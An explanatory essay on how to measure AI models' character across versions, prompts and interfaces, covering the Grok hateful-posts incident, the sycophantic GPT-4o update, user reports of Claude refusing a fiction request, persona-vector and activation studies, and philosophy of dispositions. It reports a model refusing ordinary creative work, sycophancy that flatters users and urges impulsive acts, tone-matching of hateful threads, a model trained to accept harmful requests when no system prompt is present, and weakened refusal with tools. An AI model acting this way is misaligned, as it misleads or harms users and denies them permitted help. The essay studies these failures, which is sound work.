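An instruction can leave a trained habit partly visible. Zhao and colleagues trained one of their models to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Adding a prompt with an instruction to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A ban on a few animals may well work better, since it is simpler to follow.

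### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The prompt and the training both contributed in the goblin case. xAI, however, blamed instructions alone when its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes on X. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company apologized and attributed the posts to a system update that was active for 16 hours.

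*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, reports that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to code that ran before the model added a block of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out what each part does, and identified three harmful lines. The first described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people, the second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

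xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon. It deleted the added block, restructured the code, and simulated the threads that had triggered the posts to check that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring and new checks before release, and said it would publish the new system prompt.

xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If those services ran the same weights, this is good evidence that the instructions were necessary for the failure. It is weaker evidence that the weights played no part, because another model given the same instructions might have matched the tone of a hateful thread less readily. Giving those instructions to several models would test this, but xAI reported no such test and gave no rates from its ablations.

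Outsiders could check little of this account. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people is missing from xAI's published prompt history. PolitiFact reported that xAI had also edited the public prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the prompt used after the incident still allowed such claims if empirical evidence supported them. Anyone who compared Grok in June with Grok in late July was therefore comparing different weights as well as different prompts.

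The New York Times came closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so a single average would have hidden part of the change. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers. Outsiders can easily use this method because it needs only old prompts, but it cannot restore old model weights, and it misses instructions that a company never published, such as the block that xAI blamed.

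### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before the Grok incident, OpenAI had dealt with the opposite case, in which the main fault was in the weights but the company changed the prompt first. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

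A new system prompt can reduce a behavior that the old one did not cause. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the Sunday change. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the deleted phrase had not caused the flattery, though it had looked like the cause because an employee had said that the original system message had unintended effects. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

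OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Within about a week, users may have met all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts.

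| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier | Earlier |
| April 25 to 27 | Updated | Earlier |
| Late April 27 until the rollback | Updated | Revised |
| After the rollback | Earlier | Revised, if OpenAI kept it |

This resembles a crossed design, but OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for the four periods. Such rates would have needed careful interpretation, because the periods were short, both models were in use during the rollout and the rollback, and people who heard about the problem probably tested ChatGPT for flattery.

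Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the update based on the evaluation and trial results. The problem became clear after OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback.

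### What a complaint can establish

A user's complaint can reveal a behavior that no probe was designed to detect, but one person's experience is poor evidence of how common that behavior is or where it comes from. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. The model refused, even after he explained that the story was fiction. When he sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 helped without objecting.

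The report shows that Sonnet 5 sometimes refuses such a request in the app. One refusal in two attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate from about 1% to 99%, so it can't show that Sonnet 5 refuses more than an earlier model. Grush had also met more resistance from several other models and suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards. A shared safeguard could explain this, but so could Grush's requests having become more sensitive. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of the 168 votes were for Claude having become too preachy and 39% were for having no problems, but people who read an article with that headline are not a random sample of users.

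Long use can reveal changes that short probes miss. *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, from Future of Being Human, draws on most of a year's work with Claude, including on a book. It reports that Opus 4.7 wrote in clichés where Opus 4.5 had captured the writer's voice, a decline he suspected had begun with Opus 4.6. It also reports that the writing got worse as he added more style guidance, so either the new model or the new instructions could have caused the decline. To separate the two, he could give Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 the same passages and instructions, then ask someone else to judge the results without knowing which version wrote them.

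A few days before his essay appeared, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a different set of complaints, about the company's coding product, to three changes in that product.

| Change in Claude Code, 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 |
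| System prompt instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 |

The users were right that something had become worse, but the models' weights were not the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem. The instruction about length arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so someone who switched models that day could easily have blamed the new one. When Anthropic later tested the effects of removing lines from the prompt, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The complaints were about coding quality, but a 100-word limit on final replies could also make a model seem curt.

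Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates, as reported in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Given the timing, the updates probably caused the reaction. However, the study measured how people felt about the changes, not how warmly the models replied, and unhappy users may have posted more than contented ones.

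### What users cannot see

Even a careful user who saves every conversation is missing much of the record of test conditions described at the start.

- A developer can update a model under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and did not announce the April 2025 one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In March 2026 it changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in the same way, this time with an announcement, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé "trop robotique"*.
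- Routing can send a request to a different model, as in the fallback tests described earlier.
- Memory brings details from past conversations into new ones. OpenAI saw cases in which it made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.
- Personal settings and the conversation so far also shape the tone. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, the author concluded that ChatGPT had begun to swear because it was matching his informal tone. He didn't know whether OpenAI had deliberately made it more willing to swear or had done so by accident while making it more conversational.
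- Developers try changes on small groups first. In late 2026, OpenAI merged ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes for some Pro subscribers, and one of them complained that the personality he or she had built up had vanished, as reported in TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*. A friend with the same subscription might have seen no change.

In the same TechRadar article, ChatGPT answered "How are you?" with a joke and an emoji in Chat mode but with two short, polite sentences in Work mode. The article gives only one reply from each mode and does not establish that both used the same model.

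### Usage logs and the changing mix of questions

Developers can see much that users cannot, because their logs can record which model answered, under which personality and on what date, for millions of conversations. OpenAI used such logs to trace a rare word to a personality setting used for one response in 40. Developers still need a rule for scoring the logs, and a simple word count can mislead. For example, OpenAI found that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

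A larger difficulty is that users and their questions change over time. OpenAI observed in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of conversations about personal matters and 5% of all others. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate of flattery rises from 6.5% to 9.5%, even though the model behaves as before.

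An analyst can reduce this problem by calculating the rate separately for each kind of conversation and then combining the rates in fixed proportions. In the example, holding personal conversations at 10% would give 6.5% both times. But categories are never fine enough to remove every difference. Within "personal advice", users might move from asking about awkward emails to asking about divorce. Users also react to the model, so people who enjoy flattery may stay and ask for more of it while others leave.

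In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to one of two versions over the same period, so both groups should begin with a similar mix of questions. If the new version also has a new prompt, separating the two effects requires four groups, one for each combination of model and prompt. Users' later messages may diverge because they are answering different replies. This divergence is part of the effect on users, but it makes the conversations harder to compare turn by turn.

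Random assignment also can't make up for a poor measure. In its trial of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people tended to like the flattering model. Scoring the same conversations directly for sycophancy might have revealed the problem before the full release.

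## Measurements taken inside the model

Researchers who use probes, audits or usage logs infer a model's character from what it writes. Anyone who has the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. Activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so recording them does not remove the effect of the interface.

### How to compute a trait direction

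A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for a direction along which a trait varies.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a common procedure for finding such directions. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show its opposite, using 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the remaining replies on each side and subtract:

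v = h̄(with trait) − h̄(without trait)

The reading for a new reply with average activation h is its projection onto this direction:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| is the length of v.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. Replies with the trait average (4, 3) and replies without it average (1, −1), so v is (3, 4), with a length of 5. A new reply at (2, 1) has a reading of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.0. The two averages have readings of 4.8 and −0.2, so the new reply lies 44% of the way from "without" to "with". A reply at (6, −2) also has a reading of 2.0, because the projection does not measure differences at right angles to v.

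Researchers test whether a direction affects behavior by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the replies become more sycophantic, the direction influences sycophancy, but it may influence other things too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared directions computed from final responses with directions computed from written rationales for the same choices. The response-based directions were more likely to include unrelated habits, such as dismissiveness and low engagement. Similarly, if frank replies to the story about Anna and Hannah are longer than flattering ones, a "frankness" direction may partly measure length.

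### Personality scores from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turn such readings into personality scores with a method called PVNI (Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation). They run a model under three prompts: one that encourages a trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. A judge model scores the encouraged and discouraged replies from 0 to 100. The activations show how far the neutral condition lies between the other two, and this fraction, c, gives the neutral score:

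score = s(discouraged) + c × [s(encouraged) − s(discouraged)]

In the two-dimensional example, c is 0.44 if the neutral replies average (2, 1). If the judge gives the two extremes 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.44 × 80 = 45.2.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 with ten sets of questions per method. They compared PVNI with two questionnaires designed for humans, which are sensitive to wording, and with a judge's scores for answers to open questions. The table gives the lowest and highest standard deviations among the three models on a 100-point scale.

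| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged open answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.8–6.4 | 2.8–3.7 | 1.1–3.6 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 6.9–7.5 | 3.0–5.3 | 1.9–6.9 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Extraversion | 9.8–11.2 | 7.1–14.9 | 4.4–24.9 | 1.3–5.9 |
| Agreeableness | 5.1–6.3 | 2.2–4.2 | 0.5–3.5 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 8.6–18.1 | 8.3–9.0 | 2.9–5.0 | 0.8–1.4 |

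PVNI varied least for every trait in every model, and also when the researchers changed the role-play instructions instead of the questions. The comparison with questionnaires is slightly uneven, because the researchers reworded the questionnaire items but used entirely different questions about the same trait to test PVNI. The comparison with open answers is fairer because the researchers made the same changes for both.

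A score with low variance can still be wrong. Mistral's extraversion score was 75 on the shorter questionnaire, 71 on the longer one, 37 from open answers and 60 from PVNI.

PVNI could miss a real change because it measures the neutral condition relative to the same model's extremes. Suppose a new version is more extraverted under all three prompts, and its activations all shift by (3, 4). The raw reading for neutral replies rises from 2.0 to 7.0, but c stays at 0.44. The score can then rise only if the judge scores the extremes higher, and encouraged replies that already score nearly 100 can't go much higher. The same cancellation is useful when the shift is unrelated to the trait, such as one caused by a longer system prompt.

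A better test would be to change the trait deliberately, for example by training a model to be more outgoing, and compare the shift in scores with the noise. If scores rose by 24 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8, and by 2 points on PVNI with a standard deviation of 1, the questionnaire would detect the change more easily, because its scores would have moved three standard deviations rather than two. Ma and colleagues tested only stability under changed prompts, so their results can't distinguish a stable trait from an insensitive instrument.

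### The Assistant Axis moves during a conversation

Readings can also change within a single conversation, even though the weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average for all fully played roles from the default assistant's average. The result, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

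Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be someone else. Keeping Qwen's and Llama's activations above a set level on the axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, regardless of which of three models played the user. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis. Comparing two versions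 on this axis therefore requires sending both the same messages.

A position far from the assistant end doesn't identify a particular character. The angel and demon roles lie at similar distances from that end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers to later questions. Across roles, the correlation between position and harmful answers was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true direction of the assistant persona.

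Other readings also change with the persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. With the default assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but with a malicious persona it is high for phishing. A product's memory feature can also change internal readings as well as replies. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), memories of a user's preferences pushed activations in the same direction as explicit instructions did, even when the memories were irrelevant to the task.

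### Harmfulness stays readable when refusal falls

The staged tool experiment described earlier, in which visible tools made eight models refuse fewer harmful requests, also included internal measurements. Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to know whether tools stop a model from representing a request as harmful or change the effect of that representation. They computed one harm direction from harmful and harmless requests in conversation, and another from requests with tools.

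The conversational direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. In pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one had the higher reading 76% to 91% of the time with tools, depending on the model, and 81% to 95% of the time without them. Guessing would give 50%. The drop is far too small to suggest that the models no longer distinguished harmful requests.

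The larger change was in the level of harm at which models refused, which was higher with tools in all eight models. For example, a model might refuse requests with a harm reading above 2 in conversation but only those above 6 with tools, so it would refuse a request with a reading of 4 in conversation and carry it out with tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates at matched readings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points between the two settings. The gap was smaller for the most harmful requests.

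This interpretation assumes that a reading means the same thing with and without tools, which is measurement invariance again. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted the readings, though no more along the harm direction than along random ones. If tools added 4 to every reading, the threshold would appear to rise from 2 to 6 without any change in refusal. Such a shift can't explain why refusal rates fell, but it makes the size of the threshold's rise uncertain, as do the different scoring rules in the two settings.

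*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "character" for a lasting internal disposition learned in training and "persona" for what appears in a given context, so a model can have a disposition that most prompts never activate. The tool experiment shows that the activations contain information about harm, but this is limited evidence of such a disposition, because a model can represent a request as harmful without being disposed to refuse it.

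The distinction is useful for the story probe. If a model doesn't mention that the name Anna has changed to Hannah, its activations might show whether it detected the change. A developer could then decide whether to train the model to read more carefully or to mention such changes more often.

### Matching directions between versions

Comparing two interfaces on the same weights is the easier case, because all the activations are in the same space. Even then, one direction may not suit both interfaces. The cosine between two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the tool experiment, the cosine between the harm directions with and without tools was 0.22 to 0.71, while directions computed from different halves of the data in the same setting had cosines of at least 0.94.

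New weights add another problem, because each set of weights has its own activation space. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), small models trained separately on the same task had activation spaces rotated relative to one another. Suppose a new version behaves exactly like the old one in the two-dimensional example, but its activation space is rotated by 90 degrees. Replies with the trait now average (−3, 4), and replies without it average (1, 1). Both average 1.4 along the old direction, so the new version seems to have lost the trait.

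McCann could correct for this by fitting a rotation to activations from the same texts in both models. The largest models in that study had only 70 million weights, so it is unclear how well the correction works for large commercial models.

Successive versions may have more in common if they come from the same pretrained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest usable directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones but still changed the finished chat model's behavior as intended. The researchers had to correct for the overall size of the activations, which varied considerably during training. Without this correction, a version whose activations were twice as large would get readings twice as high, even if it behaved the same.

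Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction matches closely between models, because a roughly right direction can still push a model the right way. A measurement also needs the right zero and scale. *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction for reducing visible doubt from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to larger ones, and steering with it worked in every size tested, up to 235 billion. Reading the larger models' activations with the small model's tools worked much less well. Reconstructions kept 33% to 39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model.

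The mapping can also erase the change a tester is looking for. If a new version is colder on every text used to fit the map, a map with a constant term, like the one in *VERS*, can remove this uniform difference as part of the change of coordinates. The fitting texts then act like anchor items that have shifted.

The alternative is to compute the direction separately in each version, using the same questions, instructions and filtering rules. Even identical prompts may not isolate the same trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined the replies used to compute their sycophancy directions, they found that indirectness became less common as OLMo's training progressed. Two versions' sycophancy directions could therefore reflect different kinds of flattery. Running both versions over the same written examples avoids this problem, but it measures how they process existing flattery rather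 than how they produce it.

Some directions may be impossible to compute in one of the versions. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract the same 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in the first model and layer 15 in the second. For a few traits, the standard method gave no usable result, in one case because the model refused to write the examples. For Qwen, a full search took about 10 hours per trait on one graphics processor. A behavioral probe that scored the model's ordinary replies to 20 to 40 prompts predicted the full search's classification for about 90% of traits.

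A tester can avoid matching coordinates between versions by comparing how each one positions roles relative to one another. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimension separating roles ordered them very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. A tester could use this to check whether the default assistant has moved closer to "counselor" and further from "evaluator" between versions. The method works less well for finer distinctions, since Gemma's third dimension had almost nothing in common with the other two models'.

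Outsiders can't take these measurements on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because their APIs return text but not activations. They could run a closed model's replies through an open model and record the open model's activations, but that would only add another automated judge of the text. Developers can measure their own models directly. For a model that always reasons, they would have to decide whether to average activations over the reasoning, the answer or both. Lu and colleagues avoided this choice by testing models without reasoning.

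## Whether a measured difference belongs to the model or to the interface

A developer who had tested every combination of model and interface, and recorded the activations in each, would still have to decide which results describe the new model's character. In the invented table from the first section, the new model was 10 points franker than the old one in the old interface and 10 points less frank in the new interface. More runs would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which one describes the model's character.

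Whether a measured difference belongs to the model or to the interface depends on what character is. It could be a property of the weights, a property of the whole product, or a pattern in how replies change with conditions. *The Artificial Self* argues that people can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity in many places, including around the instance, the model and the persona. The choice of boundary affects comparisons between versions.

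### Character in the weights and the search for a neutral condition

The view that a model's character is in its weights fits how developers produce that character. Anthropic explains that a model learns to represent many personas because it needs them to predict text. Later training makes the helpful assistant its usual persona. Both stages change the weights, which stay the same when a company edits its system prompt. On this view, testers should compare versions in the bare condition, because a prompt can only add to the model's character or cover it up.

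An empty system prompt is also a test condition. Training shapes how a model behaves without instructions, and can tie a habit to the absence of a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. Users of a chat product also never encounter the model without a system prompt, so there must be some other reason to treat an empty one as neutral.

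One possible reason is convenience. The bare condition is easy to repeat, and a convention can be useful without being natural, as when surveyors measure heights from sea level. However, the difference in height between two mountains is the same whatever level the surveyors choose as zero. The difference between two models is

difference in interface i = [α(new) − α(old)] + [γ(new, i) − γ(old, i)]

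where α is the model effect and γ the interaction. If there is no interaction, the second bracket is zero and every interface gives the same answer, so nobody needs a neutral one. If there is an interaction, as with the reversed order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the choice of interface can decide which model looks more cautious. Convenience is then a poor reason to trust one interface over another. Using the average, α, doesn't avoid the problem, because it changes whenever the tester adds an interface to the study.

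In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that people in a chat are addressing the model. *Where is the Mind?* gives his three reasons. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent description. The first two reasons matter little to a tester, who always runs the weights and is looking for lasting traits. The third is the interaction problem on a larger scale. Someone who holds that people are addressing the model can reply that a thing may behave differently in different circumstances without itself changing, as the same glass breaks on stone and survives on carpet.

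### Masks and finks

Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions. Bird (2004) states the simplest account of them, the simple conditional analysis:

x has the disposition if and only if x would yield the manifestation if it underwent the stimulus.

For fragility, the stimulus is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. Bird thinks the analysis is false because of two kinds of exception, finks and antidotes, which many philosophers call masks.

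The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains finks and masks. C. B. Martin imagined an electrical wire attached to a device, the fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire. In one version, the device makes a live wire dead just before contact, so the wire loses its disposition to conduct electricity whenever something is about to trigger it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. If someone hits the glass, it stays whole, although its structure is as fragile as before. The packing is a mask because it leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass.

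OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex looks more like packing, because it leaves the weights unchanged and is present from the start of the conversation instead of arriving with the trigger. But a prompt also changes the model's activations. If the goblins come from an active playful persona, the ban might switch that persona off. The same ban could therefore mask a disposition of the weights while removing one from the current conversation. An instruction to stop joking if the user seems upset would be closer to a fink, since the playful persona could stay active until the user seemed upset.

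A filter that sends risky requests to another model is also like a fink for the product, because the product loses the selected model's dispositions just when a request is about to trigger them. If the filter acts before the request reaches the selected model's weights, it is neither a mask nor a fink for those weights, because they never receive the triggering request.

Deleting the prompt, the obvious test, can't distinguish a mask, which keeps a disposition from showing, from a fink, which removes the disposition when it would otherwise show. The behavior returns in both cases, just as a glass breaks when struck once its packing is gone, and a wire conducts once the device that would stop it is gone. If the goblins return when a tester deletes the ban on them, that shows only that the ban, rather than retraining, had kept them away.

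David Lewis's account of dispositions suggests a better test. On a simplified version, an object has a disposition if one of its internal properties, kept for long enough after the stimulus, would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow, whereas the wire loses the property that made it live. A developer could ask GPT-5.5 for a metaphor with and without the ban, and each time measure its activation along an internal direction for playfulness. If the activation is equally high and only the goblin is missing, the ban masks the playfulness. If the activation is also lower under the ban, the ban has removed some of the playfulness for that conversation. This assumes that the activation means the same thing under both prompts, which is often uncertain.

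Without access to activations, a tester can look for related habits. If the ban stops the model from mentioning goblins but metaphors about wizards stay as common as before, the playful tendency is probably still active. A tester can also give the same prompt to a model that never had the habit and compare the two. The model that Zhao and colleagues had trained still accepted some harmful requests when instructed to refuse them, unlike the original, so the prompt had not made the two models alike. But a prompt that removes a tendency and sometimes fails would give the same result as one that leaves the tendency in place and blocks its expression incompletely.

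The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this way of describing the cases. They argue that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. One could likewise say that GPT-5.5 in Codex has no goblin habit, only a habit of mentioning goblins when nothing forbids it. Both descriptions predict the same replies, but they differ on whether two identical objects can have different dispositions because of their surroundings. Lewis thought they can't, so on his view identical weights have the same dispositions inside and outside Codex.

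The disagreement also arises when a developer suppresses a habit through training instead of the prompt. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who seem disposed to follow a rule but often fail to. They argue that masking can't explain the failures if some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Applied to models, their argument suggests that a prompt's ban masks a habit the model still has, but that a model whose own weights reliably block a habit doesn't straightforwardly have it. Other philosophers accept that masks and finks can be internal. In testing, an outside developer can leave out Anthropic's or OpenAI's system prompt but can't remove part of the training.

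These ideas don't provide a neutral condition either. Many philosophers define fragility as a disposition to break when struck under standard conditions, which exclude packing and finks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that "standard" may then mean only that nothing stops the glass from breaking, which makes the definition empty. A tester runs the same risk by counting every prompt that lowers frankness as a mask and every prompt that raises it as an imitation, because the model's "true" frankness is then, by definition, whatever is measured in the bare condition.

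### Character in the product or the conversation

The main reason to attribute character to the whole product is that the weights, prompt, memory, tools and filters together produce the answer a user gets. If someone asks ChatGPT for advice, flattery can lead them into a bad decision whether it comes from the weights or from a line in the prompt.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) also count the interface as part of what produces a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they define the simulator that plays characters as the base model together with a sampling procedure and a suitable user interface. They write that "it is role-play all the way down," meaning that the characters depend entirely on the simulator and no more authentic speaker stands behind them.

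In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes the agent as playing a distribution of characters instead of a single fixed one. A score of 70% on the story probe could then come from a mixture of mostly frank characters and some flatterers, rather than from one character that is frank 70% of the time. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) sets aside image input, reasoning, tool use and memory to keep the entity under discussion simple, but these are some of the layers most likely to differ between releases.

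Chalmers holds that the interlocutor in a conversation is a thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running instances of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers credits threads with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret their behavior as if they had beliefs and desires. He admits that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map also meets this standard. The standard is enough for a character probe, because measuring a tendency in behavior doesn't require assuming a mind.

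On Chalmers's view, each thread is a separate interlocutor, so one product involves many. A thousand fresh runs of the story probe create a thousand short-lived interlocutors, and comparing two versions means comparing two populations of them. A thread can also continue through a change of model, so a user whose request goes from Fable to Opus 5 is still talking to the same interlocutor.

*Where is the Mind?* disagrees about that last case. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each token and uses them to choose later ones. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and found that it had represented the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line. If a different model took over after that line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive only the text and have to compute its own internal results, so it might plan to end the line with "habit" instead.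 The paper concludes that such a conversation contains successive minds, if it contains any. A tester who accepts this should score the fallback model's replies separately, while a tester who follows Chalmers can pool them with the original model's.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting interlocutor is an illusion. He argues that a conversation may involve several models, connected by little more than the transcript. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the opposite possibility that a character can be a psychologically continuous entity that exists in the conversation and continues across models.

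A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* shows that a character can persist through a model's stored internal results as well as through the text of the conversation. The researchers took a conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies toward the usual assistant persona, but left the weights and the visible text unchanged. The model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the change, and identified itself as a language model every time afterwards. On 12 other questions, its average score on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (conscious being) fell from 5.5 to 2.1. The result is preliminary and comes from one model, but the shift is hard to attribute to the weights or the system prompt, because neither changed.

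Small edits are a problem for the product view, which holds that character belongs to the whole product. On this view, Opus 5 with its July prompt and Opus 5 with its October prompt are strictly different objects of measurement, so a tester can't ask how "its" character changed. One reply is that a thing can survive a change of character, so ChatGPT can become colder and still be ChatGPT. People can change this way too. Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet he is usually considered the same man.

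This reply preserves the product's identity, but someone still has to decide which edits matter. Counting changed lines doesn't settle that, since xAI blamed three lines for Grok's hateful posts, while many longer edits probably go unnoticed. Congdon makes a similar objection to Chalmers, noting that one instruction to play a villain can immediately invert a model's quasi-beliefs. An edit matters to the extent that it changes the model's responses, which have to be tested under several conditions.

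### If-then profiles

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. For most of the 20th century, they looked for traits that would show up in every situation, so that a child who was more aggressive than others at lunch would also be more aggressive in class. The correlations between behavior in different situations were usually low. Many researchers responded by averaging over situations and treating the remaining variation as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that some of this variation is part of personality. They described a person by a profile of "if-then" relations, such as doing X if A happens but Y if B happens.

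Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where researchers observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The researchers recorded behavior in five situations:

- another child teased or threatened the child
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child
- an adult gave a warning
- an adult imposed a time-out

They scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, which removed the effect of all children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly.

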